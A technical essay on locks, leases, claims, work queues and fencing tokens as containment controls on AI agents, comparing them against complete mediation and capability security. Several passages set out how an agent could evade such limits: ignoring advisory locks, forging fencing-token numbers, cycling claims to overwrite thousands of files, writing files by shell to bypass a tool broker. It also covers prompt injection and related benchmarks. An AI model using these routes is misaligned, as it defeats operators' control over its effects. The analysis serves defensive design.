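# Locks, leases and work queues as safety controls on AI agents

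## Locks, leases, claims and work queues, and what it means to limit an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line, a file editor, a database connection or the controls of a group of servers. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tool calls as the only way such an agent can observe or change anything outside its own record of the session. Tool calls are therefore the natural place to put a check. The agent's record can also go out of date between calls, because a value it read ten minutes ago stays there even if the original has since changed.

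A single agent is slow because a language model produces its output piece by piece, and it can handle only a limited amount of material at once. Developers therefore run several agents in parallel. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can start a team of parallel sessions, and Kimi's Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. In early 2026, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler from scratch (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and had 100,000 lines of code. It could build the Linux kernel.

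Agents working on the same job usually share some resource. Carlini gave each agent its own copy of the code, but all of them sent their changes to one repository, managed by the version-control program git. Lyu and colleagues point out, however, that nobody can duplicate a production database or a live Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run software under common management) for every agent that works on it. Changes to such systems take effect immediately. Agents on a single machine also share its disk, memory and network ports.

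Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes two Claude Code instances working on the same application. Each wrote a database migration, a numbered script that changes the structure of a database, and both chose number 267. The two different scripts had the same filename, so the second silently overwrote the first. Database engineers call this a lost update and have worked on the problem since the 1970s.

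### The mechanisms

A lock gives one party the exclusive right to use a resource until that party releases the lock. On Linux, a program can lock a file by calling flock, and a second program that makes the same call will wait, or get an error if its call specified not to wait. If Meiklejohn's agents had needed a lock on a shared list of migrations before choosing a number, the second agent would have found 267 taken and used 268.

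A lease is a right that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. In *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, an agent can lease an instrument for its sole use. Any other agent that asks gets a refusal, along with the holder's name and the expiry time. If the holder crashes, it stops renewing and the instrument comes free. (Each grant also raises a counter, a fencing token, so that the instrument can reject a task sent under an old lease.)

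Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea at Stanford for file caching, where workstations kept local copies of files and a server had to determine when it could safely change the originals. A lease of about ten seconds let a workstation reuse its copy without checking with the server. If the workstation crashed or lost its network connection, the server only had to wait for the lease to expire.

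A claim is a record that a named agent has taken a task or resource. Carlini's agents made claims by writing text files into a folder called current_tasks. One agent might add parse_if_statement.txt, and if another tried to claim the same task, git's synchronization forced the second agent to pick a different one. Course slides from UT Austin use a directory instead of a text file, which works because the command that creates a directory fails if the directory already exists.

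A work queue holds tasks that workers take one at a time, reporting when they finish each one. The shared task list described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* works this way. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can take a task that depends on an unfinished one. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task at the same time.

Two further methods come from databases, where one piece of work often touches several records. In two-phase locking, each party locks whatever it reads or writes, and takes no new lock once it has released one. An agent that reads the list of migrations and then edits the schema file keeps the first lock until it has the second, so no one else can change the list in between. In optimistic concurrency control, parties work without locks, and a write fails if what the writer read has since changed. Two agents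 might both see 266 as the latest migration. The first writes 267, the system rejects the second agent's write because the list has changed, and the second agent starts again.

Both methods aim at serializability, which means the outcome matches what the parties would have produced by running one after another in some order. Their designers had in mind transactions that last milliseconds, but agents can spend minutes between a read and a write, which makes waiting and starting again slow.

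### Advisory and enforced mechanisms

Most exclusive locks exclude less than their name suggests. The kernel lets only one process at a time hold an exclusive flock lock on a file, but according to Linux man-pages' *flock(2)*, a process with suitable permissions can ignore the lock and read or write the file anyway. Such a mechanism is advisory, meaning that it works only if agents consult and obey it, whereas an enforced mechanism blocks actions that break its rules.

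The flock call can produce either an advisory or an enforced lock, depending on where the file is stored. Since version 5.5, Linux has enforced flock locks on SMB network drives, so other attempts to read or write a locked file fail with an error. A developer can therefore test a team of agents on such a drive, see the locks hold, and then lose the enforcement by moving the same code to a local disk.

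Advisory locks are the norm, and engineers have often preferred them. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service built on advisory locks. Some instances of the service handled tens of thousands of clients at once. A blog post on the paper, *The Chubby lock service for loosely coupled distributed systems* (2015), reproduces its explanation that a client does not need lock F to access file F, and that holding the lock does not stop other clients from accessing the file. Google's engineers rejected enforced locks, in part because advisory ones make debugging and administration easier.

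Linux once offered enforced locks on ordinary files, a feature that dated back to System V Unix. System V's designers wanted protection against "poorly written code", according to the old documentation, which is preserved in *fs*, the kernel patch that removed the feature. Linux 5.15 and later versions do not support it, according to *fcntl.2* (2021).

The preference makes sense when one team writes all the programs and can make sure each one requests the lock. But an agent decides what to do at each step, so an advisory lock restrains it only when it checks for the lock and respects it. Agents may do this most of the time, which experiments could test. Containment, however, means a limit on an agent's effects that holds whatever the agent decides to do, and by that definition an advisory lock provides no containment.

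It also matters what the enforcement protects. In Carlini's system, git reliably kept two agents from registering the same claim, but nothing tied the claim to the files an agent could edit. This caused little trouble while the work consisted of hundreds of separate failing tests. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, which amounted to one enormous task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Anthropic likewise warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes, even though a lock protects task claiming.

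*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system that uses a lease to control writes to files. Only one session at a time can hold the lease, which gives it the right to publish final results. The built-in tools for writing files and running shell commands block writes to the output folder from any other session, and they restrict the publishing session to paths it declared beforehand. If an agent can write to the folder without passing this check, the lease doesn't reliably limit it. The system then lacks complete mediation, the condition that every action on a resource passes through the check.

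### Failing open, failing closed, and waiting forever

Any check will sometimes break or be unable to determine whether an action is allowed. It fails open if it then lets the action through, and fails closed if it blocks the action.

Gray and Cheriton gave an example of each in 1989. Suppose a workstation holding a lease on a file stops responding, and another user wants to change the file. Their server made the other user wait until the lease expired. The Andrew file system, which they used for comparison, let the change proceed, so the unresponsive workstation could keep using the old version until its next check, up to ten minutes later.

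The same mechanism can fail closed in some cases and fail open in others. In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a broker, a trusted program that sits between an agent and its tools and admits or refuses each action. The broker fails closed on operations it does not recognise and targets it cannot identify, refusing both. But when a healthy task missed a renewal and its lease expired, the broker allowed another task's destructive action. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole system "fail closed" without saying which kinds of uncertainty the term covers.

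Obeying a command is sometimes safer than refusing it. *LAP* makes an exception for the emergency stop so that no lock prevents anyone from halting a runaway machine. An instrument must obey the stop even if the sender's credentials do not mention stopping, and even if another agent holds the lease. The sender must be authenticated and hold, or have recently held, some valid lease or credential on that instrument.

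Computer scientists sort the requirements on such systems into safety properties (nothing bad happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety". For a lock, the safety property is that no two agents ever hold it at once, and the liveness property is that every agent waiting for it eventually gets it. Suppose two agents use two-phase locking, and one holds the migration list and wants the schema file while the other holds the schema file and wants the list. They will wait for each other forever, and neither will finish its work, even though no safety property has been violated.

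An agent that crashes while holding a plain lock causes the same kind of standstill. A lease limits the wait, but it adds the assumption that the old holder has stopped by the time the lease ends. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the workstation checked its own lease before each use of a file, and this could still fail if the server's clock ran fast or the workstation's ran slow. Carlini remarks that Claude cannot tell time, so for an agent, that check presumably has to sit in the software around the model.

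Containment is a safety property, so a broker that refused every action would satisfy it perfectly. But operators also want their agents to finish tasks, and each measure that helps them do so (a shorter lease, an automatic retry, an override) adds a way for the limit to fail.

### Order and entitlement

Suppose an agent is training a model and saves its progress to a shared directory every hour. A second agent needs disk space for its own job. It requests the lock on the directory, waits for the first agent to finish saving, takes the lock, deletes everything in the directory, and releases the lock. The second agent has coordinated correctly, and the run is serializable because the outcome is the same as running the save and then the deletion in series, but the first agent has still lost its work.

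The lock settled the order of the actions, but not whether the second agent was entitled to delete the files. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about their own field, where a correctly serialized overwrite can still displace a healthy incumbent (the task that already holds the resource). They note that adding a lock changes the order of events but does not change anyone's right to displace the incumbent.

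The distinction is older than language models. Miller (2006) observed in *Robust Composition* that access control mostly deals with who may cause which effects on which objects, and concurrency control mostly deals with when. Access control needs a careful notion of authority, which Miller and Shapiro had earlier distinguished from permission in *Paradigm Regained*. Permission covers what a program may do directly to the things it can reach, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including those it gets other programs to carry out.

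Two Unix commands that can copy a file show how much authority a small job can involve. The command cp receives two filenames and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The command cat, used with redirection, receives two files that are already open and needs no other access. Like cp, an agent with a general-purpose shell has broad access, whatever its current task.

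Claiming a task does not narrow an agent's authority. An agent that claims "fix the parser" signals other agents to leave the parser alone, but it can still do everything it could do before. In Claude Code teams, according to Anthropic, teammates generally start with the lead agent's permission mode, and if the lead runs with permission checks switched off, so do all the teammates. An agent may also have indirect authority, since it could ask another agent to perform an action it is not allowed to perform itself. Anthropic's rules for teams bar teammates from getting around a refusal in this way.

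Permissions are also inadequate without control over the order in which agents act. Both of Meiklejohn's agents were allowed to add a migration, so even a flawless permission system would have let both writes through.

The two questions overlap in places, and Miller argued for treating them together, partly because some guarantees about message order are so weak that they allow a race which breaks an access rule. Leases also involve both questions. The publishing lease in *Apodex 1.1* sets an order and also takes a power away from every session that does not hold it. How much this limits an agent depends on who can get the lease. If any agent can get it by asking, enforcement keeps agents from acting at the same time, but an agent that waits its turn can still do anything the lease allows.

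Several kinds of evidence show how these mechanisms behave. In fault tests, engineers crash or pause parts of a running lock service, or cut its network, and look for cases where two clients both act as if they hold the lock. Model checking and mathematical proof can cover every behaviour of a design, but the results apply to the software only as far as it matches the model. Some experiments give an agent a job that needs a resource already in use. Each case in *ClashBench* (2026), for example, has an incumbent task, a requested task and a shared resource. In some cases, the agent can replace the incumbent task's data without triggering an error. Other experiments have several agents compete for the same state and measure speed, cost and correctness. Engineering reports such as Carlini's and Meiklejohn's describe real work, but they have no control group and can include only the failures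 that somebody noticed.

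## What each mechanism limits, and on what conditions

Much about these mechanisms can be worked out from their definitions, without testing. This section assumes for now that each one works as designed and that every agent respects it. The comparison also includes two ways of working without locks: the version check used in optimistic concurrency control, and the private copy that each of Carlini's agents edited and later merged into the shared code.

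| Mechanism | What it limits | What it leaves open | If the holder crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | One resource, to one holder, until release | What the holder does with the resource, and everything else | Others may wait until someone clears the lock |
| Lease | One resource, to one holder, until a set time | The same as a lock | Others wait until the lease expires |
| Claim | One task or resource, to one named agent | Every tool and file the agent could already use | The claim stays until someone removes it |
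| Work queue | One task at a time for each worker | How the worker does the task | The task goes to another worker, or stays marked as in progress |
| Version check | Writes based on an out-of-date read | Any write by an agent that has just read the file | Nothing needs clearing |
| Private copy | Changes to the shared files, until the merge | Everything outside the copy, and what the merge contains | The shared files stay as they were |

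A holder that is allowed to renew its lease any number of times can keep the resource forever, despite the lease's time limit.

Whether a lock survives a crash depends on how the developers built it. The kernel frees a flock lock when the process that took it ends, but a lock that consists of a directory or a database row stays until someone deletes it. Many agents start a new process for each shell command, so even without a crash, a flock lock that an agent takes in one command may be gone before the next command starts.

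A work queue does limit numbers. If five workers take all their work from one queue, no more than five tasks run at once, however long the queue grows. That helps an operator control costs and load, although workers that can add tasks to the queue can keep it going indefinitely. (Most queues also hand a crashed worker's task to someone else, which creates the problem of repeated actions.)

A version check rejects stale writes, but it doesn't limit what an agent can write. An agent can wipe a file by reading it, learning that the current version is 12, and sending an empty file with that number. Even the protection against stale writes can be optional. In Google's Chubby, according to *The Chubby lock service for loosely coupled distributed systems*, a client may attach a version number to a write, which then succeeds only if the number is current. If the client leaves the number out, Chubby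 doesn't check the version.

The private copy comes closest to containment. If the agent has no access to the shared files, nothing it does to its copy can damage them. But somebody has to decide what to merge, and Carlini's agents merged their own work. Automatic merging catches only some mistakes. If one agent changes the arguments of a function while another adds a call to the old version in a different file, git will merge both changes without reporting a conflict.

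### Four conditions for containment

Containment has to hold even for an agent that ignores the rules, so it relies on four conditions instead of assuming good behaviour. Every action on the resource must pass through the check (complete mediation), and the check must identify the holder in a way the agent cannot forge. The check must happen at the moment the action takes effect, and it must refuse the action when it cannot reach a decision.

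Most of this is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight design principles, and one of them, complete mediation, already covers identity and timing. It calls for a check on every access to every object, even during recovery and maintenance, a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and skepticism toward any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

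The practical argument for refusing by default is that bugs are more likely to be noticed. If a mechanism grants permissions one by one, a bug will usually block something legitimate, and a user will complain. A bug in a mechanism that lists what to forbid will usually allow something it should have blocked, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Shared text files can't establish which agent made a claim, because an agent can write any name it likes. Stronger schemes use cryptography. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an experiment on credentials for agents, one type of credential works only with a proof made with a private key. The experiment tested eight cases fixed in advance, including a thief who had the credential but not the key, and a proof that someone had already used. The service gave the right answer in all eight, which shows that the code works but is little evidence of how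 it would fare against a determined attacker.

The timing of a lease check is easy to get wrong. Unix checks a program's permissions when it opens a file and does not repeat the check for each later write. If a developer adds a lease check at the same point, an agent can open the file while its lease is valid and keep writing after the lease has ended. A request sent while an agent holds a lock can also arrive after the lock has passed to another holder. To handle this, Chubby uses a sequencer, a string describing the lock that the holder sends with each request. The server that manages the resource is supposed to check the string and reject the request if the lock has a new holder.

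Complete mediation is probably the hardest condition to meet with agents, because so many have shell access. A broker may check every call to a file-writing tool, but this achieves little if the agent can write the same file with a line of Python.

### One claimed file out of 4,000

Suppose a company keeps 4,000 files in a store. An agent claims one of them, config.yaml, for 30 minutes. The agent's credential lets it write to all 4,000 files for eight hours. Twenty other agents have each claimed one other file.

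If the claims are advisory, the agent can write to all 4,000 files for eight hours, including the 20 that someone else has claimed. The agent's claim covers 30 file-minutes, while its credential covers 1,920,000. The list of claims therefore understates what the agent can do by a factor of 64,000.

If the store checks claims on every write, the limit on the agent depends on which writes the store rejects. It could reject a write only when another agent has claimed the file. This is the natural design for preventing collisions, and it still lets the agent write to 3,980 files. If the store instead rejects every write unless the writer holds a current claim on that file, the agent can write to one file for 30 minutes.

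Even then, the agent may be able to claim another file. If the store allows one claim at a time, and claiming, overwriting and releasing a file takes five seconds, the agent could overwrite all 3,980 unclaimed files in about five and a half hours, well before its credential expires. The store would have met all four conditions throughout. Those conditions ensure that a limit holds, but how tight it is depends on who hands out the claims.

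Someone other than the agent has to decide which claims it may have. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* includes credentials with and without such limits. Its broadest credential has a valid signature, a named task and an expiry time, but no restriction on actions or resources, much like the eight-hour credential here. A narrower one lists the permitted actions and resources. The researchers wrote that list for each task, the model could not extend it, and the service checked each request against it before acting.

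With a list like that, the agent has authority over only one file for 30 minutes, plus whatever follows from writing to it. If config.yaml controls how the company deploys its website, the effects could still be large.

### Expiry cuts both ways

When the 30-minute lease expires, the agent loses both its right to write to the file and its protection against changes by other agents. Suppose it has rewritten only half the file by then. The store rejects the second half at minute 31. At minute 32 another agent claims the file, finds it broken, and restores last week's version, which erases the first agent's work even though every check worked as designed.

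A short lease therefore helps with containment but is bad for a holder that is still working. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar dilemma about withdrawing a user's access to a file they are using. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file turns out to be sensitive, but cutting the user off may cause serious disruption.

Gray and Cheriton could recommend ten-second leases because their workstations sent every write straight to the server, so a workstation lost no work when its lease ran out. An agent whose lease runs out in the middle of an edit could lose the unfinished work.

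The holder also gets less time than the server grants. Gray and Cheriton gave the usable term as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the term at the server, m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time to process it at each end, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between clocks. They expected message times in milliseconds, so the difference hardly mattered. A language model can be much slower. If an agent needs a minute to produce a write, it has to start at least a minute before the lease ends, and a ten-second lease would be useless to it.

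A crashed holder looks the same from the outside as a slow one. Engineers who run clusters therefore switch off a suspect machine, or block its access to the disk, before another takes over. For an agent, the equivalent would be to stop its process and cancel its credentials before releasing its claim. This protects the new holder but leaves the old one's work unfinished. Chubby has a milder measure for servers that cannot test sequencers. When a holder fails or becomes unreachable, the service keeps the lock from everyone else for a period that the client chooses, up to a minute. The cap stops a faulty client from tying up a resource for long.

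Zhu and colleagues argue that elapsed time is the wrong thing to measure because it does not show that the incumbent has stopped. They suggest reliable renewal, a grace period that depends on the incumbent's health, or a trusted supervisor that can vouch for the incumbent.

### Whether a lease can be a security control

A serious objection to using any of these mechanisms for containment is that their designers assumed the parties want to cooperate, while security engineers assume that some are hostile. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages but excludes certain Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily instead of stopping. Chubby's designers thought enforced locks would add no significant value, because a buggy or malicious process has many chances to corrupt data when no one holds a lock. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excludes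 features that only prevent mistakes.

In the simplest version of fencing tokens that the Chubby paper describes, the file server only compares numbers. This is enough to stop a message that arrives late, but a hostile agent can make up a number. If the current token is 57, the agent can send 1,000, and the server will accept the write. If the server then treats 1,000 as current, it will also reject the rightful holder's writes.

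The usual reply comes from capability security. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object named on it. A lease is a capability with an expiry date if it comes with a token that the agent cannot forge, the token names one resource, and the resource checks the token on every action. Such a lease does not depend on the agent's goodwill.

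Capabilities are hard to revoke because programs pass them to one another. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* examines this conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later. Some theorists claimed to prove that capability systems could not support revocation at all. Miller and Shapiro attributed that result to an analysis that looked only at the arrangement of access rights. The expiry date helps because all copies of a ticket stop working at the same time, so nobody has to track them down. But an agent that goes wrong in minute two keeps its access until minute 30, unless the ticket can also be cancelled early.

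The reply works only for a lease that is the agent's sole way to reach the resource. In a strict capability system, a program starts with no access and gets only what its tickets allow. An agent that also holds a general credential is no more contained than before, even if its lease is perfectly enforced. The Chubby paper makes a similar point about malicious processes, and it applies to most leases in use today, because developers add them to systems where the agents already have broad access.

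### Authorisation systems and a mutex

Several recent systems start with what an agent is entitled to do, mainly to guard against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page take over an agent that reads them.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a set of rules between an agent and its tools. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to Alice. An ordinary program blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Before a change takes effect, a solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise it goes through automatically, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

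Progent checks tool calls at the right moment and refuses them by default, but its mediation is weak. Shi and colleagues reason that all of an agent's outside effects pass through tool calls, yet the rules cover only the tool's name and arguments. If an agent may both edit and run a build script, a rule that allows the script allows anything the agent puts in it.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's data, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These reductions came from the good rules the language model wrote, not from the guarantee about shrinking permissions, because the simulated user in these tests approved every expansion. On AgentDojo, the model's first set of rules alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography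 to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results could lead the update process to loosen them. The solver prevents the process from loosening rules silently, but this gives no protection if the approver accepts every expansion.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) moves the check to the server that owns the resource. In its system, PAuth, the user signs the text of a task, and each server works out from that text exactly which calls to expect. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed message that the agent cannot alter. Chase then accepts a $300 payment to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

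PAuth let through all 100 tasks in a test with fully specified wording, and it stopped all 634 calls that the researchers had designed to stray from the task. With the original, vaguer wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. On servers that use it, PAuth comes close to meeting all four conditions, although it stops a call by asking the user, who could still approve it. Servers that have not installed PAuth do not enforce its limits.

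Neither system tracks who else is using a resource, so neither would have prevented a collision like the one between Meiklejohn's two migrations. Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth does not cover this. They expect the server to use a lock to keep the Citi balance from changing between the reading and the payment. They also leave it to the server to stop an agent from replaying an authorised call in a different session.

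*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of control but keeps them separate. The first assigns trust levels to users, agents and data. An agent may read less trusted data but may not act on it until a language-model verifier has approved it. The second is a mutex, a lock that an agent must take before it changes a shared object. If the lock is taken, other agents keep requesting it until it is free, and a scheduler decides which goes first. For example, the scheduler can put live transcription of a user's speech ahead of an agent waiting to reformat the same document. The system more likely avoids deadlock because it has a single global lock, and so no second lock to wait for, than because of mutual exclusion, which is the reason Li and colleagues give.

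The mutex seems to help a lot with coordination. Li and colleagues ran ten models through 25 scenarios in which two to five agents competed for something. Each model completed at most five scenarios without SAFEFLOW and between 15 and 25 with it.

The mutex does not meet the conditions for limiting an agent. Li and colleagues describe no expiry time for it and no token for the shared object to check. They require agents to take the mutex before making a change, but do not explain what would stop an agent that skipped this step. The scheduler ranks requests by urgency, expected duration and how much the operations overlap, none of which concerns whether the agent should be making the change at all. The trust levels restrict which information an agent can act on, based on its source, so they would not stop an agent from deleting another agent's finished work at a trusted user's request.

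## Fault tests of lock services and the problem of the expired lease

A lease can expire without its holder noticing. Suppose two agents, A and B, edit a settings file in a shared store. A lock service grants 60-second leases on the file, and each grant comes with a fencing token numbered one higher than the last. A's task is to change a timeout, and B's is to add a server to a list.

| Second | Event | Store that ignores tokens | Store that checks tokens |
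|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A gets the lease with token 33 and reads the file | Returns the file | Returns the file and records 33 |
| 4 | A's model begins 90 seconds of inference | | |
| 60 | A's lease expires; B gets a lease with token 34 and reads the file | Returns the file | Returns the file and records 34 |
| 70 | B writes with token 34 | Accepts the write | Accepts the write |
| 94 | A's model finishes | | |
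| 95 | A's write arrives with token 33 | Accepts the write and loses B's change | Refuses the write |

While the model works, A's program only waits, and nothing interrupts it when the lease ends. A's write at second 95 contains the whole file as A read it at second 0, plus the new timeout. If the store accepts this write, B's server disappears from the list, although both agents obtained the lease and received a message that their write had succeeded.

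The store that checks tokens keeps one number, m, the highest token it has received. It refuses any request whose token is lower than m. Otherwise it accepts the request and sets m to that token. At second 95, A's token is 33 and m is 34, so the store refuses the request, and A has to get a new lease and read the file again. The numbers 33 and 34 come from the blog post *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016), which describes the same sequence with an ordinary program that pauses.

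Reads need to carry the token too. Suppose B is slower and writes at second 100 instead of 70. If B's read at second 60 had no token, m is still 33 at second 95, and the store accepts A's write. B then overwrites A's change with a version based on the older file. If B's read carried token 34, it raised m to 34, and the store refuses A's write. Kleppmann therefore asks for a token on every access under the lock.

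Fencing is less useful for containing an agent than for keeping writes in order. If B never requests the lease, m stays at 33, and A can still write at second 95 or any later time. To stop A when its lease expires, the store would have to check the time itself or confirm with the lock service that A still holds the lease. A token also does not limit what the current holder does. *LAP* addresses this separately by allowing a lease on an instrument to carry a budget. The instrument must refuse any task that would take the total cost over that budget.

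### Chubby's sequencers

By 2006, Google's engineers were using a remedy for late requests called a sequencer, which a lock holder sends with its requests. According to *The Chubby lock service for loosely coupled distributed systems*, the sequencer contains the lock's name, whether the holder has exclusive or shared use, and a generation number that rises each time the lock goes from free to held. A file server can check the sequencer against its local copy of Chubby's records, which would stop A's late write even if B had not yet contacted the file server. Alternatively, it can compare the sequencer with the most recent one it has seen, which is the rule in the table and requires no connection to Chubby.

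Existing programs needed little change. To elect a master that writes to a file server, a developer had to add one statement to the client to acquire the lock, one parameter to its write requests, and an if-statement to the file server. Google's engineers thought numbering every message in a complex system would be too much work, so they numbered only those that relied on a lock. They also remarked that many programmers think they know how to use locks but are usually wrong, especially when the programs run on several machines.

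### When a holder has to stop

If the resource does not check tokens, the holder must stop on its own before its lease of L seconds expires. Suppose the holder's clock and the service's clock differ in rate by at most ε, so that the holder's counts at least L(1 − ε) seconds while the service's counts L. The holder starts a timer just before it sends its request, and the service starts its own later, when it grants the lease. If the holder stops when its timer reads L(1 − ε), the service's timer cannot have passed L, so nobody else has the lock yet.

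With a 60-second lease and an ε of 1%, the holder must stop after 59.4 seconds. It must start its timer before sending the request. If it started the timer only when the reply arrived, and the reply took 20 seconds, it would stop 79.4 seconds after asking. The service might have given the lock to another agent nearly 20 seconds before that.

In practice ε is much smaller than 1%. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?*, a post by a researcher at the database company MongoDB, adds up the worst-case clock errors. A cheap quartz oscillator may be off by 50 parts per million, and the software that corrects a clock may speed it up or slow it down by another 1,000. Two clocks drifting apart as fast as possible would differ by 2,100 parts per million, or about an eighth of a second over a 60-second lease. In *Bodega* (2025), a design for replicated storage, the lease holder stops slightly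 before the term ends, and the machine that granted the lease waits slightly longer than the term. Both approaches work even if the two clocks show different times of day.

Delays are a bigger problem than clocks. A write that leaves the holder at 59 seconds might reach the store at 65. If d is the longest possible time between the holder's last check of its lease and the moment the write takes effect, that check must come no later than

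L(1 − ε) − d

on the holder's timer. If d is 5 seconds, the last safe check is at 54.4 seconds. If d is more than 59.4 seconds, there is no safe moment at all, and if d has no upper limit, no lease is long enough. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network held up packets for about 90 seconds. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the usable term did not include the outgoing write, and it did not have to, because the server that granted their leases also stored the files.

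Much of an agent's delay comes from inference, which happens before the tool call, so checking the lease just before the write is a simple and fairly effective precaution. The software around A's model can check the lease at second 94, find that it has expired, and discard the write. But Kleppmann objects to such checks because a program can pause at any instant, including between the check and the write. An agent's lease can also expire in that interval without any pause, because a single tool call may run a script that spends two minutes on tests before it changes anything.

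The lease length L is also hard to choose. Suppose 99 model calls in 100 finish within 20 seconds and the other takes about three minutes. If an agent makes 500 calls a day, each under a fresh 60-second lease, about five leases a day will expire before the call finishes. A five-minute lease would prevent this, but after a crash other agents could have to wait up to five minutes for the lock.

The surrounding software could instead renew the lease while the model works. A slow answer would then not cause the lease to expire, but a stuck agent could keep the resource indefinitely, because the renewals show only that the surrounding software is running. Chubby's client library renews in this way, typically for 12 seconds at a time. If no renewal arrives by the library's cautious estimate of the deadline, it warns the application, holds back further calls to Chubby, and tries to reconnect for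 up to 45 seconds. An agent's software would need to hold back every tool call that relied on the lease, including calls to other services.

### Kleppmann and Sanfilippo on Redlock

Kleppmann's post is a critique of Redlock, a locking algorithm for the data store Redis. A client that uses Redlock asks several independent Redis servers, usually five, for the same lock, and holds it if a majority grant it. The client reads the clock before and after asking. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, it may then use the lock for the original term, minus the time it spent acquiring the lock and an allowance for clock drift. If the term is 30 seconds, acquiring the lock takes 0.2 seconds and the allowance is 1% of the term, the client has 29.5 seconds left.

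Kleppmann distinguished two reasons for using a lock. One is to avoid duplicating work, and if the lock fails, a customer might get the same email twice. The other is to keep data correct, and if that lock fails, a file might be corrupted or a patient might get the wrong dose of a drug. He thought a single Redis server was enough for the first purpose and five were wasteful, and he considered Redlock unsafe for the second.

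One of his reasons was that Redlock had no fencing tokens. It gave each lock a random value, which is unique but does not increase, so a store cannot tell which of two values is newer. Pauses long enough to matter did occur in practice. The HBase database once had this bug, and some programs had stopped for several minutes while the language runtime reclaimed memory.

Kleppmann also objected that Redlock relies on timing even to decide which client has the lock. Suppose client 1 gets the lock on servers A, B and C. The clock on C jumps forward, so C drops the lock early. Client 2 then gets it on C, D and E, and both clients have a majority of the five servers. Kleppmann preferred consensus algorithms, which stay correct however long the delays are and use clocks only to avoid waiting forever.

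Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and designed Redlock, replied the next day on his blog, antirez (2016). He found it strange to require a resource that can reject late writes, because a developer with such a resource may not need a strong lock. He argued that people use distributed locks mostly where the resource has no such protection, for example when they move physical objects or call another company's service.

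Sanfilippo thought Redlock's random value was enough if the resource could check it. A client writes its value into the resource before starting work, and its final write succeeds only if that value is still there. This prevents lost updates. But suppose client A pauses just after getting the lock, client B takes over and writes its own value, and then A resumes and replaces B's value with its own. B's final write now fails and A's succeeds, so the data stays consistent but the result comes from the client whose lease ended long ago. If the value had been a number that increased with each lock grant, the store could have rejected A's write.

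Sanfilippo said that Redlock needs clocks that run at roughly the same rate, and that administrators can prevent them from jumping. He accepted that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, which doesn't jump when somebody changes the time. He also addressed a scenario in which a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way. Redlock reads the clock again after the replies arrive, so the client would discover that it was too late. He appears to be right about that case. He acknowledged that a pause after the second reading still defeats the lock, and said that every lock with an expiry time has this problem.

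Kleppmann added a note in which he said Sanfilippo had made some good points but stood by his own conclusions. They still disagreed about whether well-run machines keep time reliably enough for a lock that protects important data, and whether resources can realistically be expected to check tokens. *The Redlock Algorithm* reports that both accept fencing as the stronger guarantee where a resource supports it. The specification maintained by Valkey, which split off from Redis, promises mutual exclusion only for a limited time after the client gets the lock.

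Sanfilippo's point about resources fairly describes what agents work with, since a payment service or an email server will not usually check a token from somebody else's lock service. But this is a reason to trust the lock less, because nothing then stops a late action. Fencing has a further limit with such actions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that when a lease expires, an action the holder has already sent still goes ahead, and a new token is no evidence that the earlier action did not happen. If A sent a payment at second 59 and B takes over with token 34, B has to ask the bank whether the money has gone.

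### Jepsen's test of etcd

Kleppmann advised using a proper consensus system with fencing tokens for locks that protect data. One such system is etcd, the key-value store where Kubernetes keeps a cluster's state. It copies its data to several machines, which agree on each change through the Raft consensus algorithm. Jepsen, a company that tests databases by deliberately causing faults, examined version 3.4.3 with the etcd team and published the results as *etcd 3.4.3* (2020).

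Jepsen ran etcd on clusters of five machines. The testers cut the network to isolate one machine, split the cluster in two, or leave overlapping groups that could each reach a majority. They crashed and paused machines, sometimes targeting the leader. They also set clocks wrong by up to hundreds of seconds, and added and removed machines during the run.

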